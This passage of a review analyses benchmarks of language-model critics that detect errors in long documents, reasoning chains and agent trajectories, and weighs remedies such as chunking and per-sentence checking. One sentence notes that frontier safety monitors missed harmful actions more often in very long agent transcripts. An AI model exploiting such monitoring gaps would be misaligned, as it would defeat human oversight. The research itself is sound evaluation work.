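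They also built a hard subset of 24 documents, each 32,000 to 120,000 words long, with 83 errors in total. The best F1 scores of 10% to 17% for bylaws and prospectuses probably come from this subset, since the main set leaves out documents of more than 16,000 words. With so few errors, finding one more or one fewer would noticeably change a score. The published settings limit the Qwen models to a context window of 32,768 tokens, which many of these documents probably exceed. Unlike in FIND, some of the missed errors may therefore have been in text the model never received.

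He et al. claim that models find errors best at the end of a document and worst in the middle, based on a table of scores for three parts of each document. Seven of the nine models scored highest at the end. Of the other two, Qwen3-14B did best at the beginning (22.7, against 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end), and GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle. However, the difference between the beginning and the middle is small, with average scores of 7.1 and 6.5, compared with 10.4 for the end.

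The table doesn't name the measure behind these scores, and it leaves out GPT-4o, the best model. It also doesn't explain which part of the document an error belongs to when the error is a contradiction between a statement at the beginning and one at the end.

He and colleagues compare the pattern to the primacy and recency effects, people's tendency to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in between. The comparison is only an analogy, because they didn't vary the models or the documents in a way that would show whether a similar process is at work.

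### Contradictions among similar sentences

Real documents make it difficult to control what else might count as a contradiction. Sileo (2025), in *Logic Haystacks*, avoided this by generating simple English sentences from logical formulas. A short example has three lines:

- L0: Everyone who is happy is rich.
- L1: Mary is happy.
- L2: Nina is rich.

Given the claim "Mary is not rich", the model has to name L0 and L1, the lines that together contradict it. The full test has 8 to 2,048 such sentences, up to about 25,000 tokens, with one to three evidence sentences. Sileo used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to make sure the other sentences didn't contradict one another. He also kept only examples in which removing any evidence sentence would remove the contradiction, so each example has a single right answer.

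The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several versions of Llama 3.1. All were nearly perfect at finding a single fact in texts of at least 32,000 tokens. Yet their scores on this test had dropped sharply by the time the text reached 128 sentences, or only about 1,600 tokens. When the task required two evidence sentences, no model scored above 20% on texts of 1,024 sentences.

The score is the number of correctly named lines divided by the number of distinct lines in the model's answer and the right answer combined. A model that names one right line and one wrong line gets a third of a point. If a model always named two lines, a score below 20% would mean it missed both evidence sentences at least 40% of the time.

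The kind of filler mattered as well as the length. Scores were much higher when sentences from unrelated essays replaced the generated ones. The models' wrong answers often shared words with the claim but didn't contradict it. Similar surrounding text also did much more harm than unrelated text in Zhang and colleagues' work with math problems.

In a variation closer to a critic's job, Sileo moved the claim from the prompt to a random place in the text and asked the models to find the lines that contradicted one another. The task became much harder, even with the unrelated essays as filler. The models no longer had a known claim to compare with every sentence, so any sentence might be part of the contradiction. They still had an advantage over most critics, since the prompt told them how many lines to find.

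These models are from 2024, and the prompt told them to answer without explanation. Sileo reports that step-by-step reasoning made no drastic difference in early experiments, but newer models trained to reason at length might do much better. The test is most useful for showing that a model can retrieve any sentence and still fail to combine two of them.

### Checking a claim against a long source

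Checking whether a long source supports a particular claim is easier than looking for contradictions throughout a document, because one side of the comparison is known. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to decide whether evidence in a text supported or refuted a claim, using about 8,900 claims. They put the relevant evidence at 11 positions in texts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and used a Wikipedia article about llamas as filler.

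Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time when given only the evidence and 62% of the time with no evidence. When the evidence was in the middle of the filler, its accuracy was between 52% and 63%, depending on length, so it sometimes did worse than with no evidence. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B scored between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle, and it did worst on the same claims when the evidence was at the very end.

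Some of the claims depend on several pieces of evidence, but Bernardelle and colleagues moved those pieces as a single block. The experiment therefore tests the effects of position and length, but not the effect of distance between the pieces.

In *LongNovel* (2026), models judged summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters. Half of the summaries contained errors. The source texts were about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long. Each score is the average of the share of flawed summaries that the model flagged and the share of error-free summaries that it passed, so guessing would give 50%.

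The paper describes a downward trend with length, but not all of the better models follow it. From the shortest to the longest texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67.0% and GPT-5.2 from 78.5% to 74.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 78.5% to 83.0%. With only 100 summaries at the greatest length, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so Claude's decline and DeepSeek's rise could both be due to chance.

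Models with the same average can also fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, had the same scores as Claude at the shortest and longest lengths. But a second published measure implies that, on the longest texts, Claude correctly judged about two-thirds of both the flawed and the sound summaries, while DeepSeek-V3 correctly judged about 98% of one kind and 36% of the other. The figures don't show which kind was which, but if DeepSeek-V3 passed nearly every sound summary, it missed almost two-thirds of the flawed ones.

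Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% on the two longest sets because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it received. These scores reflect a failure to follow instructions, so they don't measure how well the model could recognize an error.

*LongNovel* isn't a controlled test of length, because the summaries of longer texts also compress more. A summary of a 100,000-token text has about 1,500 words, while one of a 16,000-token text has about 900, so each word of the longer summary covers nearly four times as much of the story. A statement such as "she gradually lost faith in her brother" may depend on a dozen scenes, and the models had trouble matching a series of specific events to a general statement like this.

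In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to process a long text in pieces and combine the results. It was much smaller than the general-purpose language models they compared it with, but better at detecting unsupported statements in summaries of book chapters. The task may therefore be easier than the scores of general-purpose models suggest, at least when the claim to check is known.

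### The effect of distance

None of these experiments measures the effect of distance by itself. In Sileo's test, two evidence sentences placed at random would on average be a third of the text apart, so distance grows with length. In FIND, the distance between passages probably also grew with length, and the type of document changed. The most direct evidence comes from the short texts of Levy and colleagues, in which most models reasoned better when the two key paragraphs were next to each other.

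There are two reasons to expect a similar effect in long documents. Common position encodings tend to weaken attention between distant tokens, which could make it harder to connect two figures on first reading. And if the critic processes the document in pieces, both figures may never be in its context at the same time.

But models that reason in writing may be less sensitive to distance. A model that notes every date and total as it reads can compare two of them in its notes, even if they are 200 pages apart in the document. Whether the model wrote down the first figure would then matter more than distance, and that probably depends on how important the figure looked at the time. Writing a lot isn't enough, however. In FIND, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote slightly more per document than GPT-5 but found only 43% of the planted inconsistencies, while GPT-5 found 64%.

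The effect of distance between contradictory passages is hard to test because moving either passage also changes its position in the document. Experimenters could use errors contained in a single passage for comparison. In a document of 100,000 tokens, for example, they could put a figure after 10,000 tokens and a conflicting one after 90,000. In another copy, they could move the first figure to 80,000, so that the two are only 10,000 tokens apart. In further copies, they could put a single-passage error, such as an impossible date, at each of the three positions.

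If the model finds the impossible dates equally often at every position in the document but misses more contradictions when the figures are far apart, distance is the likely cause. Asking the model whether the two figures agree would then show whether it can't compare them across 80,000 tokens or just doesn't do so unless asked. Its written reasoning might show whether it noted the first figure.

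## Errors in long reasoning and agent records

In a chain of reasoning or a record of an agent's work, each step builds on earlier ones, so one mistake can make many later steps wrong. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reading the results. Researchers call the record of its messages, actions and results a trajectory.

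*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trip-planning agent that, at step 73, recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay. Later steps checked the plan and corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities, but they kept the wrong lodging total, and the plan failed. Every step that relied on that total was also wrong, but someone fixing the agent needs to know about step 73. Some tests therefore ask critics to find the first error, or the decisive error whose correction would have let the task succeed, rather than list every flawed step.

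Many errors do no lasting harm. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the errors in 50 failed agent runs totaling 1,373 steps. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but only one error in each run was critical, meaning that it caused the failure. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 errors (62%). Another 22 were never repaired but had no effect. For example, one step counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count. The remaining 104 persisted to the end of the run, which makes them easy to mistake for the cause of the failure.

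Agents recover less often from their first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports on 2,620 runs in which humans labeled every step. Agents recovered after the first mistake in 30.5% of runs and never noticed it in 38.5%. Qi and colleagues excluded critical errors from their 62% repair rate, so these results don't conflict with it.

### Long chains of reasoning

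*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 chains of reasoning about math, programming, science and general puzzles, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and human annotators marked the sections with errors.

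General-purpose models acted as critics, reading each whole chain and listing its flawed sections. The researchers also tested process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, and counted a section as flawed if its score was more than one standard deviation below the dataset average.

The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, had 57% recall, 37% precision and an F1 of 41%. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had 30% recall, 35% precision and an F1 of 29%. The reward model's F1 can be lower than both its recall and precision because the researchers calculated F1 for each chain and then averaged the results.

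Critics did worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models scored lower overall, but their scores stayed fairly level as chains got longer. He, Li and colleagues attribute this to the models scoring sections one after another instead of processing the whole chain at once.

That could help because a process reward model scores every section, so it can't stop after a few reports as a critic writing a list might. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% would fall below the researchers' cutoff, or about two sections in a chain of 10 and eight in a chain of 50. The cutoff also stays the same in longer chains, so the standard for flagging a section doesn't rise as the number of possible false alarms grows.

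But scoring sections one at a time doesn't necessarily prevent diluted attention, because a process reward model usually reads the earlier sections too. The scores may also stay level partly because these models are weak. A model that flagged 16% of sections at random would score about the same on long chains as on medium ones if the share of flawed sections stayed the same.

Another possible explanation for the critics' decline is that models tend to write more about problems they find hard. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of math problems peaked at 93% for chains of moderate length and fell to 44% for the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy on its longest tenth was 84%, only a few points below its peak. Length is therefore a sign of difficulty for some models but not for others. Since DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the chains in DeltaBench,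 critics may have done worse on long chains partly because the problems were harder. Separate results for each model that wrote the chains would help test this.

Most critics recognized calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. DeepSeek-V3 had F1 scores of 36% and 23%, respectively. Critics would therefore score lower on long chains if those chains contain more strategy errors, even if length itself had no effect.

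### Judging every step of an agent's work

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, which included answering questions with web search, using software tools and serving simulated customers. Experts labeled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral (reasonable but making little progress) or incorrect. After an error, they also labeled every step that depended on it as incorrect, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to an independent part of the task.

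Twenty models then labeled the same steps. Step accuracy is the share of labels that match the experts'. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly identifies the first incorrect step or correctly finds no errors. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

Trajectory length affects first-error accuracy, although Fan and colleagues write that it doesn't. To judge an error-free run correctly, a critic has to avoid a false alarm at every step. A critic that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will correctly judge 77% of error-free runs with five steps, but only 44% of those with 16. To find a late error, it also has to pass every correct step before it. Part of the larger fall is therefore expected even if the critic judges each step equally well in short and long runs.

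Step accuracy avoids this problem, but it depends on how many of the steps are wrong. Models in this test labeled too many steps correct, and failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets. In the customer service tasks, experts labeled 89% of steps correct in successful runs but only 47% in failed runs. A critic that labeled every step correct would get those same accuracy scores. If the longest quarter of runs contains more failures, this critic's accuracy will be lower there, even though length doesn't affect how it labels steps.

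The runs were also fairly short. In the web research tasks, even failed runs averaged only eight agent steps, and 12% had 16 or more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created WhoAndWhen, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. A critic has to name the decisive error and the agent that made it. To define the decisive error, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted accordingly. Step t is a decisive error if

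Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps qualify, the right answer is the earliest.

Three experts assigned the labels by reading the records and judging what would have happened, not by running the experiment this definition describes. The labeling took them 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, each with at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and had between 5 and 130 steps. Given each of these 58 records all at once, GPT-4o named the right step 4.4% of the time, versus 4.2% for random guessing. Its accuracy declined with length and was close to zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps.

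The researchers also showed GPT-4o one step at a time and stopped when it reported a mistake. This raised accuracy to 7.9%, but accuracy fell even more steeply with length. Reading in small steps therefore doesn't guarantee scores as stable as those of DeltaBench's process reward models. Those models score every section, whereas GPT-4o's search ended at the first reported mistake, so a false alarm could keep it from reaching the real error.

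Newer models do much better. Qi and colleagues tested seven, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the runs from WhoAndWhen and another dataset, AgentDebugBench. The models' average accuracy still declined as the runs got longer. The researchers also labeled 486 failed runs of their own to create a third dataset, TrajErrBench. The table shows the average of the seven models' published scores for each dataset, along with the chance of guessing the right step in a run of average length.

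| Source of the failed runs | Average steps | Average accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhoAndWhen, automatically assembled teams | 9 | 40% | 11% |
| AgentDebugBench, research questions | 29 | 30% | 3% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 | 46% | 3% |
| WhoAndWhen, Magentic-One | 52 | 18% | 2% |
| AgentDebugBench, online shopping | 52 | 22% | 2% |
| AgentDebugBench, household text game | 60 | 13% | 2% |
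| TrajErrBench, software engineering | 120 | 14% | 1% |

The kind of task matters too. Models did better on 29-step customer service runs than on nine-step WhoAndWhen runs. They did no better on the text game than on software engineering, although the software runs were twice as long. Research from May 2026 found a similar effect of length in safety monitoring, where frontier models missed harmful actions more often in very long agent transcripts than in short ones.

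### How much of the decline is due to guessing

A critic that guesses at random which step contains the error is right 1/n of the time in a run of n steps, which is 10% for 10 steps and 1% for 100. Accuracy therefore falls with length even for a critic that understands nothing in the run.

This could explain all of GPT-4o's decline on WhoAndWhen. A random guess would be right between 6% and 20% of the time in the shortest group of runs, which had 5 to 17 steps, and about 1% of the time in the longest. GPT-4o was barely better than chance overall. There were only 58 runs in five groups, so one more or one fewer correct answer would visibly change the curve. We can learn almost nothing about the effect of length from this result, though it is good evidence that the task was too hard for GPT-4o.

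Guessing explains much less of the decline in newer models. Suppose a critic knows the right step in a share k of runs and guesses at random in the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

The baseline methods in Qi and colleagues' tests scored 35% to 50% on short runs but below 15% on long ones. If a critic scored 40% on runs of 10 steps and 15% on runs of 100, k, the score corrected for guessing, would be 33% and 14%. The lower chance of guessing correctly on the longer runs would therefore account for about 6 of the 25 points lost.

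A critic might also detect every error but fail to identify the critical one. In the 50 runs that the annotators checked, 28% of the steps contained an error. At that rate, a 10-step run would average 2.8 errors and a 100-step run would average 28. A critic that found them all and picked one at random would name the critical error about 36% of the time in the short run and 4% in the long one. This decline is steeper than the measured one, even though the critic detects every error at both lengths. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, but Qi and colleagues report only that the number of errors rises with length.

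The 1/n baseline can also be too low, because errors aren't spread evenly across positions. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) makes this point about the decisive errors in WhoAndWhen. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show how much a critic can gain by guessing from position alone. In one benchmark, always naming the fourth turn was right for 26% of 163 failures. In another set of 3,276 runs, the last step was the error 52% of the time. A critic should have to beat the best such guess before anyone credits it with finding errors.

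Counting near misses as correct doesn't remove the effect of length. On the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 4% to 43% when Zhang, Yin and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one. But that range covers up to 11 steps, so a random guess would succeed about 48% of the time in a 20-step run and about 11% of the time in a 100-step run.

### Other differences between short and long runs

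These comparisons are observational, even after allowing for guessing. LongRCA Bench shows that the relationship between length and accuracy can be uneven. It has 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, and the error that caused the failure typically came 48 steps before the end. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each record at once and found the exact step in 7.6% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 17% of a sample of 200 runs.

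All six methods that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested were most accurate on the shortest group of runs. But accuracy didn't keep falling after that, and their own method's accuracy rose from 18.6% to 23.6% between the two longest groups. Accuracy also didn't consistently fall as the number of steps after the error grew. The groups contained different mixes of tasks, and the researchers warn against treating their comparison as a measure of the causal effect of length.

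*Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear trend with token count in WhoAndWhen's shorter runs. These runs have at most ten steps, so the number of possible answers barely changes as the text gets longer. This could mean that extra steps do more harm than extra words, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and 126 runs. In the much longer Magentic-One records, the paper found that naming the exact step was particularly hard.

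Long runs are also harder for people to label. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs differed by more than 20 steps. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and removed the cases they couldn't resolve. Qi and colleagues dropped 24 of 110 software engineering runs because no two of the three annotators had chosen the same step. If the remaining labels are less reliable for long runs, even a perfect critic would score lower on those runs.

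Some wrong answers may be counting mistakes. *DoVer* (2025) found that models checking WhoAndWhen records sometimes gave a step number beyond the end of the record. Numbering the steps improved accuracy substantially, but accuracy stayed around 20% even with GPT-5. *DoVer* also found that some WhoAndWhen labels were uncertain, for example when a run contained several attempts with different strategies.

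Missing text could explain part of the decline that Qi and colleagues found. They cut every record to at most 16,384 tokens when they asked a model directly for the critical step, and shortened individual steps to 2,048 characters. A software engineering run of 120 steps would have about 137 tokens per step on average, while a run of nine steps could keep nearly everything. Allowing more characters per step didn't raise accuracy, but that doesn't show whether removing the overall limit would have.

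### Adding text while keeping the error fixed

Xu and Gao came closer to a controlled test, although they were studying something else. They used 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each with 30 steps and one planted error. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error because of how the benchmark's creators planted it. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning about the task where it was missing, which made the records longer without changing the error or the number of steps.

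GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points from 58.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.0 points from 57.2%. Filling the blanks with the same generic sentence each time lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points, so the content of the added text probably mattered more than its length. Even the larger losses are small compared with the gap between short and long runs in the observational comparisons. But the test covered only one game and one run length, and GPT-4.1's loss could be close to zero.

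By contrast, models that Xu and Gao had trained on these runs scored nearly 100% on the original records but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning. The models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which was a side effect of how the errors were planted and unrelated to the errors themselves.

The wording of a planted error can also reveal it. In another benchmark, a simple word-based classifier given only one turn at a time detected 66% of planted errors but just 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, given the run so far, detected 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. Spotting a clue within a single step doesn't require comparing distant steps, so it may be just as easy in a long record. Tests with planted errors could therefore underestimate how much length affects the detection of natural ones.

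### When the critic reasons at length

A critic that reasons before answering could note earlier results, check later steps against them and work out which errors the agent fixed. AgentProcessBench compares several models with and without this reasoning.

| Model | Step accuracy without reasoning | Step accuracy with reasoning | First-error accuracy without reasoning | First-error accuracy with reasoning |
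|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |

Reasoning usually helped, and for most of these models it helped more with finding the first error than with labeling steps in general. On the longest quarter of runs, Gemini 3 Flash lost a lot of accuracy without reasoning, but its accuracy stayed fairly stable with reasoning. Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make critics more robust to length, which is plausible, but this is the only model they single out. They also report that every model lost at least 3.8 points of step accuracy and 10.8 points of first-error accuracy. If that includes Gemini with reasoning, its accuracy still fell considerably, even though they call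 it "relatively stable".

Earlier reasoning models showed no such advantage. On DeltaBench, OpenAI's o1-preview had an F1 of 27%, well below the 38% of GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1's score may be low partly because it had written some of the chains, and it performed 36% worse on its own reasoning than on other models'. On the Magentic-One runs in WhoAndWhen, o1 named the right step 10% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3%, but those are only six and two correct answers.

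More reasoning can also make a critic less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers and varied how much the judges could write. On one set of math problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when its limit rose from 10 tokens to 8,192. Its mistakes were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, because it followed the reasoning instead of checking the answer independently. But on questions about what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% with more reasoning.

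The same danger exists when later steps follow correctly from an early mistake. A critic could retrace the hotel budget from step 74 onward and find that every sum adds up. To find the error, it would have to go back to the original listing and notice that the prices were for one night.

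## Ways to recover missed errors

A critic would have a good chance of catching the hotel mistake in step 73 if someone showed it only that step and the original listing, and asked whether the prices matched. Most remedies for missed errors try to narrow the critic's task about that much without knowing in advance which step contains the error. Some split the text, some keep it whole and narrow the question, and others have the critic take notes, search or read again. Most take more computation than a single reading. A few raise the critic's score only by removing false alarms, so they don't recover any missed errors.

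### Splitting the text into pieces

Chunking means splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one separately. Sovrano and colleagues tried a simple version on their 794 files with security bugs. They cut each file into blocks of whole lines, with a maximum size of 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters, and gave the model one block at a time. They used the same prompt as for whole files.

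Recall rose by an average of more than 37% compared with using whole files. In absolute terms, average recall over six models and three types of bug rose from about 38% to 51%. The table shows results for two of the models, at the piece size that gave the highest recall for each type of bug.

| Model and type of bug | Recall, whole files | Recall, pieces | Piece size (characters) | Pieces judged correctly |
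|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, path traversal | 60% | 66% | 6,500 | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SQL injection | 47% | 63% | 500 | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, cross-site scripting | 24% | 40% | 500 | 49% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, path traversal | 48% | 55% | 3,000 | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, SQL injection | 43% | 66% | 500 | 12% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, cross-site scripting | 24% | 43% | 500 | 15% |

Part of this gain comes from giving the model more guesses, each with far fewer lines to choose from. The model gets one guess for a whole file. If an 8,000-character file is split into 500-character pieces, it gets 16, and a wrong guess in one piece doesn't use up the guess in another. If each piece were a single line, a model that always answered "yes" would have 100% recall without understanding any code.

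Judging by the last column, this seems to matter a lot. Mixtral 8x22B was right about only 12% of the pieces it checked for SQL injection. Since most pieces have no bug, it must have flagged the great majority of the clean ones. GPT-4 Turbo did better, but at 46% it would still raise six or seven false alarms in a file of 13 pieces, about the typical size for this type of bug. Sovrano and colleagues note that open models often beat commercial ones once the files were split into pieces, but Mixtral's slightly higher recall here doesn't show better judgment.

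The average gain also slightly overstates the benefit of chunking because it uses the best of four chunk sizes for each model and type of bug, which a user wouldn't know in advance. A fairer comparison would let the model name as many suspicious lines when it reads the whole file as it does across all the chunks. If chunking still found more bugs, the shorter input would explain the gain.

Most false alarms came from lost context. For example, all the models flagged a database query that included a user's text, because the code that made the text safe was in another piece. Sovrano and colleagues suggest including in each piece the lines that define and change the variables it uses. That could work for these three types of bug, which all involve unsafe user input, but they doubt it would help with other types.

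*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) attributes errors in systems that split long inputs to connections between pieces that no single piece contains, model confusion that grows with length, and mistakes in merging the results. Splitting the text reduces the confusion but creates the other two problems. Chunking should therefore work much better for errors that a single piece reveals, such as an impossible date, than for contradictions between pieces. In the paper's tests on long-context tasks, weak models that read pieces often beat a strong model that read everything at once.

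### Keeping the whole text but asking about one sentence

A model can check one sentence at a time and still see the full context. Domhan and Zhu do this with focus sentence prompting, the method that kept the number of reported errors stable in longer texts. The model receives the full source text, the full translation and one translated sentence between markers, with an instruction to judge only that sentence. It lists that sentence's errors, and a program repeats this for every sentence and joins the lists. The method didn't require matching translated sentences to source sentences, because the models found the right part of the source by themselves.

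The drawback is that the model must reread the document for every sentence. The longest inputs averaged 2,713 tokens and about 26 segments, so checking each segment separately means reading about 70,000 tokens. The total grows with the square of the length. A report of 100,000 tokens might have 5,000 sentences, and checking them all would mean reading 500 million tokens.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins the same way. This works here because the document can come first and the sentence to judge last. If a stored token cost a tenth as much as a new one, checking the report would cost about as much as reading 50 million new tokens, which is still 500 times the cost of reading it once. Asking about 20 sentences at a time would cut the number of questions from 5,000 to 250, but the lists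 would get longer and the model might start leaving things out again.

Focus sentence prompting also can't detect that a translator skipped a whole sentence, because it checks only sentences that appear in the translation. It would miss an omitted safety warning in a manual for the same reason. For translations, one fix would be to also check whether each source sentence is covered in the translation. Domhan and Zhu also didn't test how well the method finds errors that depend on the rest of the document, such as an inconsistent term, even though these errors are the best reason to include the whole document in the prompt.

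As an alternative, Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 43,307 translations in which people had marked the errors: 35,472 segments, 6,530 documents and 1,305 groups of five documents. The fine-tuned model reported a more consistent number of errors across the three lengths, and its rankings of translation systems stayed accurate, even for language pairs that weren't in the training data. Domhan and Zhu recommend fine-tuning where it is possible because the trained model processes each text only once and can report omitted sentences.

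But the fine-tuned model reported fewer errors than the other methods on segments and single documents, so some of its consistency comes from reporting less on short texts. This is fine for ranking translation systems, but less so for a critic meant to find every error.

### Checking code line by line

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *If LLMs Would Just Look*, applied the same idea to single lines of code. Their system, LOVA, numbers the lines and prompts a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, once per line. Every prompt contains all the code and asks about vulnerabilities anywhere in it, but tells the model to pay attention to one line number.

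LOVA then measures how the model's attention weights differ from those for a prompt that highlights no line, without using the model's answer. A small separate network, trained on code with known bugs, turns these differences into a score for each line, and LOVA reports the lines that score above 0.5. The table compares LOVA with asking the model directly which lines are vulnerable.

| Test set and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
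|---|---|---|---|
| Functions (60 lines on average), direct question | 7.8% | 43.4% | 13.1% |
| Functions, LOVA | 37.6% | 13.2% | 19.5% |
| Files (230 lines on average), direct question | 2.4% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Files, LOVA | 29.9% | 10.5% | 15.5% |

At this threshold, LOVA failed as a way to recover missed bugs. F1 rose on both sets, but only because precision rose. Recall fell to less than a third of what it had been with the direct question, where it was high because the model marked many lines, most of them harmless.

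LOVA was much better at ranking lines. In the files, its top-ranked line was faulty 35.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the direct question. As the code got longer, the top-ranked line from the direct question was faulty much less often, while LOVA's results stayed fairly steady.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from looking at each line, because LOVA's network learned from other examples in the same test sets, while the model asked directly had no such training. Li and colleagues found that highlighting lines differently lowered the scores somewhat, but they don't report a version with the trained network and no highlighting. All the code had at least one vulnerability, and none of it exceeded 4,000 tokens. The method also needs 231 readings for a 230-line file and works only with models whose attention weights are accessible.

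### Dividing reasoning into numbered steps

A critic may recognize an error but fail to locate it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether numbered steps help. Eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, solved math, science and common-sense problems by writing one step per paragraph. When an answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked it to find its first mistake.

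In one condition, the model saw its reasoning as numbered steps and gave the number of the first wrong step. In the other, it saw the same reasoning as continuous text and had to quote the exact words where the error began. An answer counted as a success if all the reasoning before the point the model chose was sound. This matters for repairing the solution because models that restarted from a sound point reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as those that restarted from a flawed one.

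Models succeeded 65.5% of the time with numbered steps and 47.5% without. Much of the gap came from unusable answers rather than failures to recognize errors. Without numbers, 26.9% of answers were unusable, compared with 0.8% with numbers. The usual reason without numbers was that the quotation didn't match the text. When the answers with and without numbers were both usable, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the first error 25% of the time with numbers and 30% without. Smaller models showed no clear difference.

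Numbering therefore helps mainly because a number is easier to report than an exact quotation. That is still a good reason to number the paragraphs of a document or the steps of an agent's record, since numbering takes almost no effort. But these solutions were short, with a median of five to ten steps depending on the model, so they don't show whether numbering helps more in longer texts. Also, three Claude models rather than people provided the right answers, and all three agreed on only 68% of the errors.

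The task was easier when the models were told that an error existed. Without that hint, they caught 55% of their own wrong solutions and accepted 89% of the right ones. Samanta and colleagues then had each model write questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answer each question without seeing the solution, and compare the answers. This should make a model less likely to follow a flawed argument to its conclusion. With this method, the models caught 59% of the wrong solutions and still accepted 89% of the right ones.

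The gain varied widely between models. Qwen 14B went from catching 21% of wrong solutions to catching 52%, while LLaMA 3B fell from 77% to 54% but raised far fewer false alarms. Verification in the full system also used many tokens, between about 3,900 and 17,800 per problem depending on the model, although the solutions of six of the eight models averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens.

### Bringing distant passages together

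To find contradictions between pieces of a document, a critic could compare every pair of pieces. With n pieces, that takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 100 pieces need 4,950. If each piece has 1,000 tokens, the critic reads about 9.9 million tokens to check a 100,000-token document. A document twice as long would need 19,900 comparisons. If 1% of the comparisons produced a false alarm, the shorter document would get about 50 false alarms. Comparing pairs might also miss a contradiction that involves three pieces, and checking every group of three in the shorter document would take 161,700 comparisons.

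*CLASH* uses a series of filters to reduce the number of comparisons. One of its test collections has 100 workplace policies with 1,755 clauses, or more than 1.5 million pairs. A model first adds a sentence to each clause saying what it covers, since "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about vacations or purchases. For each real clause, the model also writes an imaginary one that would contradict it. The system then looks for clauses similar in meaning to the real and the imaginary clause, and keeps 25 candidates for each.

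That leaves about 31,000 pairs. A cheap model, GPT-5 mini, screens them and keeps 490. A stronger model then checks each remaining pair along with the five clauses before and after each half, so it can see exceptions. GPT-5.1 checked all 490 in 73 seconds, with ten requests running at a time.

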